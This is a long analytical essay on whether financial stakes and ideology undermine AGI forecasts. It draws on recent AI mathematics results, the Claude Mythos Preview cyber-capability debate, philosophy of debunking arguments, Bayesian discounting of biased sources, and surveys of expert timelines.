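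The medallists object to how the companies are using this ability. They argue that famous problems were useful because solving one usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies treat problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions, they may produce many true statements that nobody understands, without properly crediting the earlier work they rely on. More than 7,000 people had signed the statement within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

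Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the two responses and thinks the objection "will not age well". He argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already accept results no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages. Google DeepMind is one of the companies under criticism, but Nguyen's example is fair. Gowers, who had praised the unit distance proof, also declined to sign.

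Alpöge's proof supports the medallists, at least for now. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why in a form a person could read. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument very soon.

The objection also affects how much a count of solved problems reveals about AI in general. When only people solved famous problems, a solution was good evidence that the solver had the other skills of a mathematician, such as explaining ideas and choosing worthwhile questions. A model's solution is weaker evidence of those skills.

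### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free usage. OpenAI had similarly withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months in 2019 over fears of misuse, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

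Mythos Preview drew the same accusation. An expert quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said it "smells overhyped", because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The expert also said the company seemed to be "planting seeds in the hype garden". The expert did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

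Other sceptics said that small open models could do similar things with the right setup. Fox reports this view in *5 Takes on Mythos* but does not share it. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer had drawn complaints of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

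The expert's complaint about access was reasonable. A company would keep a model from the public if it thought the model was dangerous, but also if it wanted people to think the model was extraordinary, so the restriction is poor evidence of either motive. It also prevented most people from checking for themselves.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, one of a few outsiders given access, tested the model and found a "step up" over earlier ones, with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The journalist Tom Quinn stressed that the institute could not determine from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

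### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* It separates finding flaws in software from exploiting known flaws, two abilities that Anthropic had described together.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and even the low end is a real jump. GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. Some of the benchmark scores came from the companies' own reports, but others came from the AI Security Institute and public leaderboards.

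Epoch AI also explains why some sceptics had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They were relying partly on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also too easy, so both models scored near the maximum. The sceptics had read the available evidence correctly, and better evidence appeared later.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Suitable benchmarks did not exist, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and about 3.6 times in May. This large increase fits Anthropic's claim, but Project Glasswing had also paid for an enormous amount of searching, which would find more flaws even if the searchers were no better than before.

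Two further pieces of evidence suggest that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it, though, if the tester has narrowed down where to look. Mythos Preview was also tested on curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found flaws better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test, however, because earlier scans had already caught the flaws that were easier to find.

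Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws, perhaps as good as an elite security researcher, but that it is unclear how much better it was than earlier models on the same budget. Its clearest advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. These save people time, so they could matter a lot in practice. Overall, Epoch AI says the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

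A reader who assumed that profitable claims are false would have been right about Weil's post but wrong about the Riemann hypothesis and at least half of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Trusting the companies would have led to the opposite mistakes. The profit motive was present every time, so knowing about it did not help people tell the true claims from the false ones, but it was a good reason to wait for someone else to check. That took a day for the Riemann hypothesis and two months for Mythos Preview, where part of the question remained open. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so they do not show how often companies' claims about their models are true.

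### From these models to AGI

Epoch AI could compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 because both models existed, but nobody can test the AGI that Hassabis expects in two to three years. Outsiders can check the benchmark scores and computing trends behind the forecast, but the main disagreement is about whether those trends will continue and whether they lead to AGI.

Mathematics and hacking are also unusually favourable areas for AI. A computer can check a proof, and an attempt to break into a test system either works or fails, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that succeed. Running a school or advising a patient offers no such quick check, and AGI would have to handle such work too. AI's abilities are uneven even within mathematics. The day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine described how a race to find certain elliptic curves (a type of equation) showed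 AI's current limits.

The mathematical results are still relevant to AGI. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI's system is general-purpose, and most of its October results took about as much computing as three hours of the company's ordinary ChatGPT Pro service. A general-purpose system that solves research problems is better evidence of progress towards AGI than a chess champion, though still well short of proof.

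The Erdős episode also shows that a company's exaggeration of what its current model can do reveals little about what its next one will do. Bloom was right about GPT-5, and in October 2025 it was reasonable for Tao to think that AI's most immediate use in mathematics was tedious tasks such as searching the literature. But anyone who concluded from OpenAI's blunder that AI was many years from solving important open problems would have been proved wrong by May 2026.

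AI went from finding old papers to proving the Riemann hypothesis in thirteen months. People who expect AGI by 2029 assume that AI will by then also be able to do work that can't be checked quickly and reliably, and neither the mathematics nor the hacking tests that assumption.

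## Whether the origin of a forecast bears on its truth

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2029 the way volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so critics often examine the forecasters instead. They argue that a belief that stems from profit motives or ideology deserves no credence. Philosophers have long studied arguments of this kind, mostly in debates about religion and morality, and much of what they found applies to AI.

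### The argument step by step

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of a debunking argument, which uses the causes of a belief to undermine its justification. It needs a causal premise, which identifies what produced the belief, and an epistemic premise, which says that this cause is "off track", meaning that it does not tend to lead people to the truth. Kahane mostly discusses moral beliefs that evolution may have given us, but critics of AI forecasts can use the same form:

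1. Forecasters believe that AGI is near because the belief makes them money or belongs to their ideology.
2. Money and ideology would have produced this belief whether or not AGI was near.
3. Therefore, the forecasters' belief that AGI is near is unjustified.

The conclusion of a debunking argument is about the forecasters. It does not follow that AGI is not near, or that we should believe it is not near. If someone flipped a coin to decide whether to believe in AGI by 2029, the belief would be unjustified, but AGI might still arrive in 2028. Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" for this reason.

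The temptation to infer that a belief is false from its origin is very old. *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) opens with the Greek philosopher Xenophanes's remark that if horses and cattle could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and cattle. The remark makes the Greeks' belief in human-looking gods seem suspect, but the gods could still look human.

Srinivasan mentions a rare exception in which a belief's origin does show that it is false, where someone gets the belief from an all-knowing god who always lies. Anyone who infers that AGI is far away because executives say it is near is treating the executives rather like this god. Their record doesn't support that, since OpenAI was wrong about the ten Erdős problems but Anthropic was right about the Riemann hypothesis.

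Even the modest conclusion rests on two premises that are hard to establish. The causal premise requires that money or ideology produced the belief without the influence of anything that tracks the truth. It is not enough that either played some part in the belief's history. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity if he had been a better musician, and this is no reason to doubt relativity.

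People can also acquire a belief for a bad reason and later find good ones. Kahane's example is a speculation that Karl Marx developed his theory of alienation because he had a painful skin disease. Even if the disease started him thinking, good arguments may have kept him convinced. But those arguments would not justify his belief if the disease had also made him accept any argument that supported the theory. Shane Legg was discussing AGI years before anyone had measured a scaling law, so scaling laws cannot have first persuaded him, but they may well persuade him now.

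The epistemic premise is easier to test, because a belief that tracks the truth should respond to evidence. The premise fits Musk well, because his longer-range forecast was five years away in 2020 and still five years away in 2026. Legg's estimate of 2028 has barely moved since 2011, which might mean that he ignored the evidence or that it was much as he expected. Hassabis shortened his estimate during a year in which AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, as someone following the evidence probably would have. The argument therefore works better against some forecasters than others and has to be made separately for each.

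### Causes and reasons

The novelist and scholar C. S. Lewis thought that people should establish whether a belief is wrong before they discuss the motives behind it. In his essay "Bulverism", which Lewisiana dates to 1941, he invents a man called Ezekiel Bulver who discovers that he can win arguments by explaining why his opponents are wrong without first showing that they are. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Other people may suspect wishful thinking, but they can only find out whether he is right by working through the sum. His wishes are relevant only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake.

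White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, makes a related distinction between what causes a belief and what is a reason for it. In his example, he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is his reason for it. Owning shares in an AI company, by contrast, could cause someone to believe that AGI is near without being a reason to think so.

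A person can have both a financial motive and evidence for believing a forecast. An engineer at Anthropic might believe that AGI is near partly because she owns shares and partly because she has watched a model do a week of her work in an hour. Critics who say she believes it only because of the shares need to show that watching the model made no difference, which requires evidence about her rather than about the share price.

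Srinivasan raises a deeper problem for debunking arguments, and lists White among the philosophers who share her pessimism about them. Critics who make these arguments claim that a belief shows what she calls "alethic indifference", meaning that whatever produced it has no particular tendency to produce true beliefs. But people can disagree about what produced it. A critic might say that Amodei forms his forecast by believing what investors want to hear, while Amodei would say that he extrapolates from the scaling laws. One way to choose between these descriptions is to ask whether the extrapolation is sound, but that is what they disagree about. A critic who assumes that it is unsound has given Amodei no independent reason to doubt his forecast.

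This problem is worse for moral beliefs, Srinivasan's main concern, than for forecasts. She contrasts moral disagreement with the case of William Paley, who inferred a designer from the apparent design of living things. Paley died before Darwin was born, and he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. New evidence can often change people's minds about AI too. Jessica Taylor marked her own sceptical prediction about language models as false once the models improved. People can also test a forecaster's method on short-term predictions, such as Amodei's one-year forecast about code, without first agreeing on whether AGI is near.

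### Geuss's three kinds of criticism

Critics of AI usually use "ideology" as an accusation, though it can also be a neutral word for a set of ideas. In a 1981 text that Eagleton reprints in *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three kinds of criticism of an ideology. An epistemic criticism is that the ideology contains false beliefs or mistakes about what supports them. A functional criticism is that it does something bad, such as propping up an unjust system. A genetic criticism is that people hold it because of a tainted origin or motive.

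The main charges against AI forecasts fall under different headings:

| Charge | Kind of criticism | If true, is AGI less likely to be near? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models lack an understanding that AGI would need (Bender) | Epistemic | Yes |
| AGI is not inevitable, because people choose what to build (Gebru) | Epistemic | Only if people choose not to build it |
| Extinction warnings distract from present harms (Bender, Lennard) | Functional | No |
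| Forecasts keep investors paying (Belsunces Gonçalves) | Functional | No, and the money may bring AGI closer |
| Warnings help large companies get rules that burden rivals (Ng, LeCun, Sacks) | Functional, and genetic if this is why they warn | No |
| The belief in AGI comes from seven related movements (Gebru and Torres) | Genetic | No, but agreement among members counts for less |

Only the first charge is clearly evidence about when AGI will arrive, and AI's recent results have weakened it the most. The others may still matter a great deal for what governments should do.

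Geuss's account of self-fulfilling beliefs fits the charge about investors particularly well. If people treat a group as lazy and unreliable, its members may become so, which makes the original belief true. Geuss sees nothing wrong with a self-fulfilling belief as long as the people who hold it know that it is one. He objects to using it as a justification while pretending that it merely describes the world. An executive who says that AGI is coming and that his company must therefore build it may be making this mistake. But the forecast could still come true, partly because of the money it attracts.

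Geuss is cautious about genetic criticism. He says a bad origin can make us "very suspicious" of a set of beliefs and lead us to examine them more carefully, but is not by itself a good reason to reject them. He considers one possible exception, in which people hold a belief only because of a motive they could not admit to. If admitting the motive would make them see that they had no reason for the belief, the motive would be enough to discredit it. Geuss wonders whether such cases exist, and belief in AGI does not look like one, since an executive who admitted to himself that he liked the forecast because of his shares could still look to the benchmarks for evidence.

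### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the charge of hype in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that chief executives' schemes "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. They are happy to be cynical about the executives, and they accept that we can learn a little from their motives about how far to trust them. But to learn whether AI is dangerous, we have to ask questions such as whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

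Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they and others were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before today's AI companies existed. They told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei, before he joined it, against scaling AI up. They say many people who worry today have no corporate incentive to do so, including Lina Khan, who in 2023, while leading the US agency that enforces competition law, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 15%. They also say the companies often play down the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but they say he left that threat out of the concerns he listed to Congress in 2023.

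The first part of the reply is right, and is essentially Lewis's point about the bank balance. The part about history is a different kind of argument. If the origin of a belief has no bearing on its truth, then the innocent origin of Yudkowsky's belief has no bearing on it either. The historical argument works better as an answer to the causal premise, because AI companies' profits cannot have caused a belief that people held before those companies existed.

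That answer does not work against Gebru and Torres, because they blame the movement Yudkowsky belonged to rather than the companies. The fact that he believed it first supports their historical account.

The reply is also mostly about whether powerful AI would be dangerous, with little about when it will arrive. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the behaviour of smart machines and still expect none to exist for a hundred years. Their advice to study the technology instead of the press releases is also good advice for judging dates, provided that readers can study the technology without relying on the companies.

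### When the evidence comes from interested parties

The critics' best answer is that readers often can't check the evidence behind a forecast. If a company chooses the tests, runs them on a model that nobody else can inspect and publishes the scores, its interest affects the evidence as well as the conclusion. Lewis's advice to work through the sum assumes that the man's figures are correct, and checking his arithmetic won't reveal whether he made them up.

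Dung's first premise, that humanity will be capable of building AI powerful enough to disempower it by 2100, is a good test of this answer. Dung has no AI to sell, but many of the people whose results Dung cites do. The main sources on scaling and capability are:

- Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who found the scaling laws. This was research at OpenAI, and Amodei was one of the authors.
- Brown and colleagues (2020), also at OpenAI, who showed that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples.
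- OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which gave its scores on exams and benchmarks.
- Bubeck and colleagues (2023), who explored how GPT-4 reasons across different fields. They worked at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI.
- Wei and colleagues (2022), who described abilities that appear only in larger models. Most of them worked at Google.
- Suzgun and colleagues (2022), from Google and Stanford, who tested models on tasks that had been hard for earlier ones.
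- Cotra (2020), who projected how much compute would be available for training. She worked at Open Philanthropy, which had given money to OpenAI.

Each of these sources has at least one author from an AI company or from a funder committed to the cause. Dung draws on a more mixed group of sources to answer the objection that language models lack some ingredient of intelligence. Google and DeepMind supplied much of the evidence about connecting models to robots and other agents, but several of the results about what happens inside models came from universities. For example, Li and colleagues, mostly at Harvard and MIT, trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, although its training data included no description of one.

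When Dung's paper appeared in 2024, a reader who wouldn't accept interested parties' claims without independent checks could have set aside most of its scaling measurements. Outsiders had already checked a few of them and have since checked many more.

The scaling laws have held up well, and a reader no longer has to trust any company to accept that error falls predictably with scale. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and again found power laws, although they concluded that Kaplan's team had recommended models that were too large for their training data. DeepMind also benefits if people believe in scaling, but it had no reason to protect a rival's result and corrected part of that result. In 2024 Porian and colleagues, in a study led from Tel Aviv University, reproduced the original law on public datasets and traced the disagreement to details of how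 each team had trained its models.

Brown's result is even easier to confirm, because anyone can download an open-weight model, show it a few examples of a new task and see what it does.

The claim about sudden new abilities has held up less well. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets credit for a sum only when all ten digits are right, raising its accuracy on each digit from 70% to 90% to 99% raises its score from about 3% to 35% to 90%. That looks like a sudden leap, even though the underlying skill improved steadily. The ability is still real, so this barely weakens Dung's premise. If anything, steady improvement is a better basis for extrapolation than unpredictable jumps.

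OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 show how an interested party can distort a result. The company announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In 2024 Eric Martínez of MIT found that this ranking seemed to depend on a comparison with a group containing many people who had already failed once. Against a more typical group, he estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays. GPT-4 still did well enough to pass, but OpenAI's comparison made its ability look more impressive than it was.

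Cotra's projection mostly covers years still in the future, so nobody can confirm it, but it is less extravagant than it sounds. A ten-billionfold increase over 75 years averages about 36% a year, while the compute used to train the largest models has recently grown severalfold each year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also received grants from Open Philanthropy, so it is not entirely independent, but it publishes the data and methods behind its estimates. Doubt about whether growth can continue for 75 years is a better reason for scepticism than who paid Cotra's salary.

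The critics' answer was therefore good in 2024, but it is now much weaker against Dung. AI has also since produced mathematical results that outsiders have checked line by line, which gives readers evidence of its capability.

Dung's claim that nobody has identified an important capacity that fails to improve with scale is still vulnerable to the hype critique. The lack of a known example is evidence only if people have looked hard and would have published what they found. For the largest models, the people best placed to look work for the companies, which have little to gain from announcing that an ability has stopped improving.

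In other cases the weak point is an inference, and motives are irrelevant to whether it holds. Dung compares the distance from GPT-1 to GPT-4 with the distance still left to human-level reasoning. No company supplied that comparison, but it is open to a serious objection because it is hard to say what units these distances are in or how anyone would measure them.

The critics' answer is stronger against forecasts of two to three years. Those forecasts depend heavily on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and most of the evidence for that comes from inside the companies. Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's measurement of how many workdays of effort its agents contribute, the way a university can retrain a small model.

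### Turning the argument on the critics

Lewis noticed that people who use this kind of argument, which he called Bulverism, tend to exempt themselves. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he describes it as an attempt to show that the other man has "causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often we can rationally keep a belief by deciding that the people who reject it are biased, a decision that is difficult to make fairly because we have to examine ourselves for bias too.

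The argument against the forecasters is easy to turn round:

1. Critics believe that AGI is not near because their books, reputations or research funding depend on it, or because it fits their politics.
2. These causes would have produced the belief whether or not AGI was near.
3. Therefore, the critics' belief that AGI is not near is unjustified.

The second step has some support. Bender's account of language models hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, although the models improved greatly. If Musk's unchanging five-year forecast counts against him, her unchanged account should count somewhat against her. Bender could answer that her account is about understanding rather than performance, so the new results do not contradict it. That reply is fair, but it gives a reason for her view instead of denying that she has a motive, and forecasters are entitled to defend their views in the same way.

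Kahane accepts that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. When they do, neither side gains an advantage merely by pointing at the other's motives, but neither regains its credibility, so the arguments don't cancel out. If a buyer learns that the seller paid one surveyor and a rival buyer paid another, she can no longer rely on either report, but she hasn't learned that the house has a 50% chance of being damp. Similarly, a reader who distrusts both Amodei and Bender should go back to the first-order evidence.

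Losing both kinds of testimony also weakens some claims more than others. Someone who says only that there is no good reason to expect AGI by 2029 can point to gaps in the public evidence instead of relying on the critics' word. Andrew Ng's claim that AGI is decades away is itself a forecast and needs its own support. Critics often move from the first kind of claim to the second without noticing that it needs further support.

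The chief executive of a large AI company has far more at stake in a forecast than a professor with a book to sell, although the professor may care as much about her reputation as he does about money. Unequal access to information is probably more important. The companies know things about their unreleased models that nobody else can check, whereas anyone can read and evaluate Bender's arguments about form and meaning.

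Some critics might prefer a broader argument, that every belief that depends on someone's social position is unjustified. Srinivasan points out that such arguments tend to defeat themselves. The belief that social position undermines justification is itself more common in some places, such as certain university departments, than in others. A critic who relied on the broad argument would have to give up that belief as well as other people's forecasts. The narrower argument, about a particular forecaster with a particular stake, avoids this problem but needs evidence about that person.

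Readers also have interests. Someone whose job AI might replace has reason to hope the forecasters are wrong, and someone with a pension invested in technology shares has reason to hope they are right.

### Harmful, useful to the powerful, or false

Showing that a belief serves powerful people can be an achievement even if the belief is true. Srinivasan reads Nietzsche and Michel Foucault in this way, as caring less about whether our ideas are true than about their effects. Her more recent example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped to legitimise Western intervention in former colonies and has allowed inequality to grow by concentrating on minimum standards. The philosopher John Tasioulas objected that this confuses human rights with people's imperfect attempts to put them into practice. Srinivasan replies that Moyn is describing the effects of human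 rights talk, so one can agree with him and still think that torture violates human rights.

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms also doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are true. If critics showed that legislators had neglected workers or artists because they were thinking about superintelligence, governments would have a reason to shift their attention, whatever happens in 2029.

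Leiter (2025) writes in *How Are Ideologies False?* that "sometimes, 'interests' and truth coincide," so a claim that serves someone's interests isn't necessarily false. During the pandemic, sceptics said that Covid vaccines served the drug companies. The companies may well have made money, but the vaccines also greatly reduced deaths.

Leiter finds two central mistakes in what Marx called ideology, which are presenting the interest of a particular class as everybody's interest and treating a changeable arrangement as necessary. Critics see both in the AI companies, which say that they are building AGI for the benefit of humanity and often talk as if somebody is bound to build it. If correct, these charges would be good reasons to want public control of the technology. But a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029 could still be right, even if AGI enriches shareholders more than humanity and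 people could have prevented it.

Geuss gives the example of people who think that their rulers are strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile. They are less likely to resist, which makes the rulers more secure. Their belief may be accurate, though it does not justify the rulers' power. AI companies benefit in a similar way from the belief that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build AGI instead. Checking whether that is true requires evidence about the rivals, including how much compute they have and whether a treaty could restrain them. This is a separate question from how much the belief helps the companies, which depends on what voters and governments would do if they stopped believing it.

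## How far to discount a forecaster with a stake

A forecaster's stake affects how much a reader should learn from the forecast, though it doesn't show whether the forecast is true. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that amount depends on how much more likely the forecaster was to make the statement if it is true than if it is false.

### What "soon" is worth

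Suppose a reader thinks, on evidence other than the companies' word, that there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years. The head of an AI company then tells her that AGI is coming soon. He gains from saying this, so she assumes he would say it with probability 0.95 if AGI will arrive within ten years and 0.90 if it won't. Her new estimate is the probability that he says "soon" and is right, divided by the total probability that he says "soon":

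(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 21%

Now suppose she hears the same thing from an expert with nothing to gain, who would say "soon" with probability 0.70 if it is true and 0.20 if it is false:

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 47%

The expert is less likely than the executive to say "soon" even when it is true. But when she does say it, her forecast is stronger evidence than the executive's, because she would seldom say it if it were false.

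If the executive were certain to say "soon" whatever the truth, his statement would leave the reader's estimate at 20%, where she started. "Soon" would count against AGI being near only if he were more likely to say it when AGI is far off than when it is near. This could happen if a company whose research had stalled talked about AGI to keep its investors, while one that was close kept quiet to avoid alerting rivals and regulators. If he would say "soon" with probability 0.90 when AGI is far off and 0.70 when it is near, hearing it should lower her estimate to about 16%. But critics have mostly argued that executives would say "soon" in any case, which supports only a return to 20%.

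The reader has to check that her 20% doesn't already reflect what the companies have said. If she arrived at it partly by listening to executives for years, she should first remove their influence, which may leave her below 20%.

All these probabilities are invented, so it helps to see how much the result depends on them. Suppose the executive judges the evidence exactly as the neutral expert does, except that some of the time his incentive takes over and he says "soon" regardless:

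| How often the incentive decides | Says "soon" if AGI is near | Says "soon" if it is not | Reader's estimate after "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.70 | 0.20 | 47% |
| One time in five | 0.76 | 0.36 | 35% |
| Half the time | 0.85 | 0.60 | 26% |
| Nine times in ten | 0.97 | 0.92 | 21% |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

A forecaster's statements lose most of their value as evidence once his incentives determine half of what he says, but they keep some value unless his incentives determine all of it. People who argue about whether to "trust" Amodei or Altman are often disagreeing about how much of what he says is determined by his incentives.

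### Unwelcome answers and repeated ones

The executive in the first example is much more informative when he declines to say "soon". He would decline with probability 0.05 if AGI is near and 0.10 if it is not, so the reader's estimate falls to 0.01 / 0.09, or about 11%. The same answer from the neutral expert would lower it to about 9%. A biased source is therefore nearly as useful as a neutral one when its answer goes against its interest.

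Forecasters rarely make claims that go against their employer's interest, but some do. In early 2025 Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, told AFP that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta was spending heavily on such models, so its interest does not explain his remark, but he had a rival approach of his own to promote.

When ten executives say "soon", that is only slightly stronger evidence than when one does. If their statements were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.95 / 0.90, and all ten would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to about 30%. But these executives all want investment, read the same results and listen to each other. If one of them would say "soon" regardless of the truth, the other nine probably would too, so the estimate should stay close to the 21% that one statement would justify.

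Double-counting distorts the estimate even more when the experts are neutral. If we treated statements from ten people like the expert above as independent, the estimate would rise from 20% to more than 99.99%. Agreement among ten people who had read the same papers doesn't justify that much confidence.

### What a resignation shows

When a researcher gives up a well-paid job to warn about AI, as Coxon did, that is good evidence of sincerity, because people who don't believe the warning would rarely do so. It isn't evidence that the warning is correct.

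A reader who believes a forecaster is sincere must still ask how likely an honest person in that position would be to hold the belief if it were false. Suppose that researchers at AI companies are honest but spend their days among people who expect AGI, so that a typical researcher would come to expect it soon with probability 0.70 if it is near and 0.40 if it is not. Even if the reader were certain that such a researcher was sincere, the researcher's forecast of near-term AGI would raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to about 30%. That is a larger increase than the executive's forecast produced, but much smaller than the neutral expert's.

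A single resignation is also weak evidence when it comes from a large pool of people. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in public alarm this year if AGI is far off, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it is near. The probability of at least one such resignation is about 86% if AGI is far off and more than 99% if it is near. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI is near should therefore move to about 22% if she learns only that somebody resigned. She would learn more from the number of resignations, since she should expect about two if AGI is far off and six if it is near. She would learn still more from what those people had seen.

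A bet differs from other costly statements in that only the person who turns out to be wrong pays. The million-dollar bet that Marcus offered Musk would have tested how confident each of them was. But someone who expects AGI to bring either extinction or enormous wealth for everyone has little use for the winnings from a bet about it.

### Do people with a stake expect AGI sooner?

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, looked at this question using a collection of public predictions. For each prediction, it worked out roughly the first year by which the person thought human-level AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the following medians for predictions made since 2000:

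| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Everyone else | 2101 |

AGI researchers predicted AGI earlier than other AI researchers did, as critics would expect. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic. But futurists, most of whom had no AI system to sell, gave dates as early as the AGI researchers did. The predictions were also public statements made over at least twelve years, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make such statements.

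An older survey shows a similar pattern. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025 version), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, reports answers from 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the hundred most-cited AI researchers. Enthusiasts evidently expected more of AI than leading researchers did, even when there was little money in it.

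The gaps are much smaller in the newest surveys. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, to be the best match to reality. On average, company staff and policy researchers together gave it 16%, economists 14%, superforecasters 13%, and the public, who had no special stake or knowledge, 18%.

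Differences within each group were far larger. Among company staff and policy researchers, the middle half of the answers for the "slow" scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. If a stake in AI were the main cause of early dates, colleagues who share that stake should agree more than they do.

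But Karger and colleagues' survey can't rule out a modest bias. It included only 27 people from AI companies, too few to reveal a difference of a few points. About 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and company staff willing to spend that long on it may not be typical.

A larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), answered the same question in February 2026. The median probability of the rapid scenario was 23% among company staff and policy researchers, 20% among economists, and 15% among both computer scientists and superforecasters. Critics would expect a difference in this direction, but it is smaller than the spread of answers among the company staff and policy researchers. In the panel's first three surveys, in 2025, the differences between pairs of expert groups were statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons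 (7.8%), slightly more than the 5% expected by chance.

The company heads' forecasts are further from everyone else's. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, whose reputations depend on being right rather than on AI succeeding, gave a slightly earlier date, 2047. By contrast, Hassabis estimated in October that it would take two to three years.

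Some of that difference comes from timing, because most of the mathematical results of 2026 came after the survey. Some may come from definitions. In October 2023, Katja Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating all human jobs, the 50% date was 2116. That 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question is larger than any gap the newer surveys found between people with a stake and people without one.

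### Bias, selection or inside knowledge

Even a large gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts would not show that money had affected anyone's judgement. AI Impacts points out that a gap can also arise because one group knows more, or because the people most optimistic about a field are the ones who enter it.

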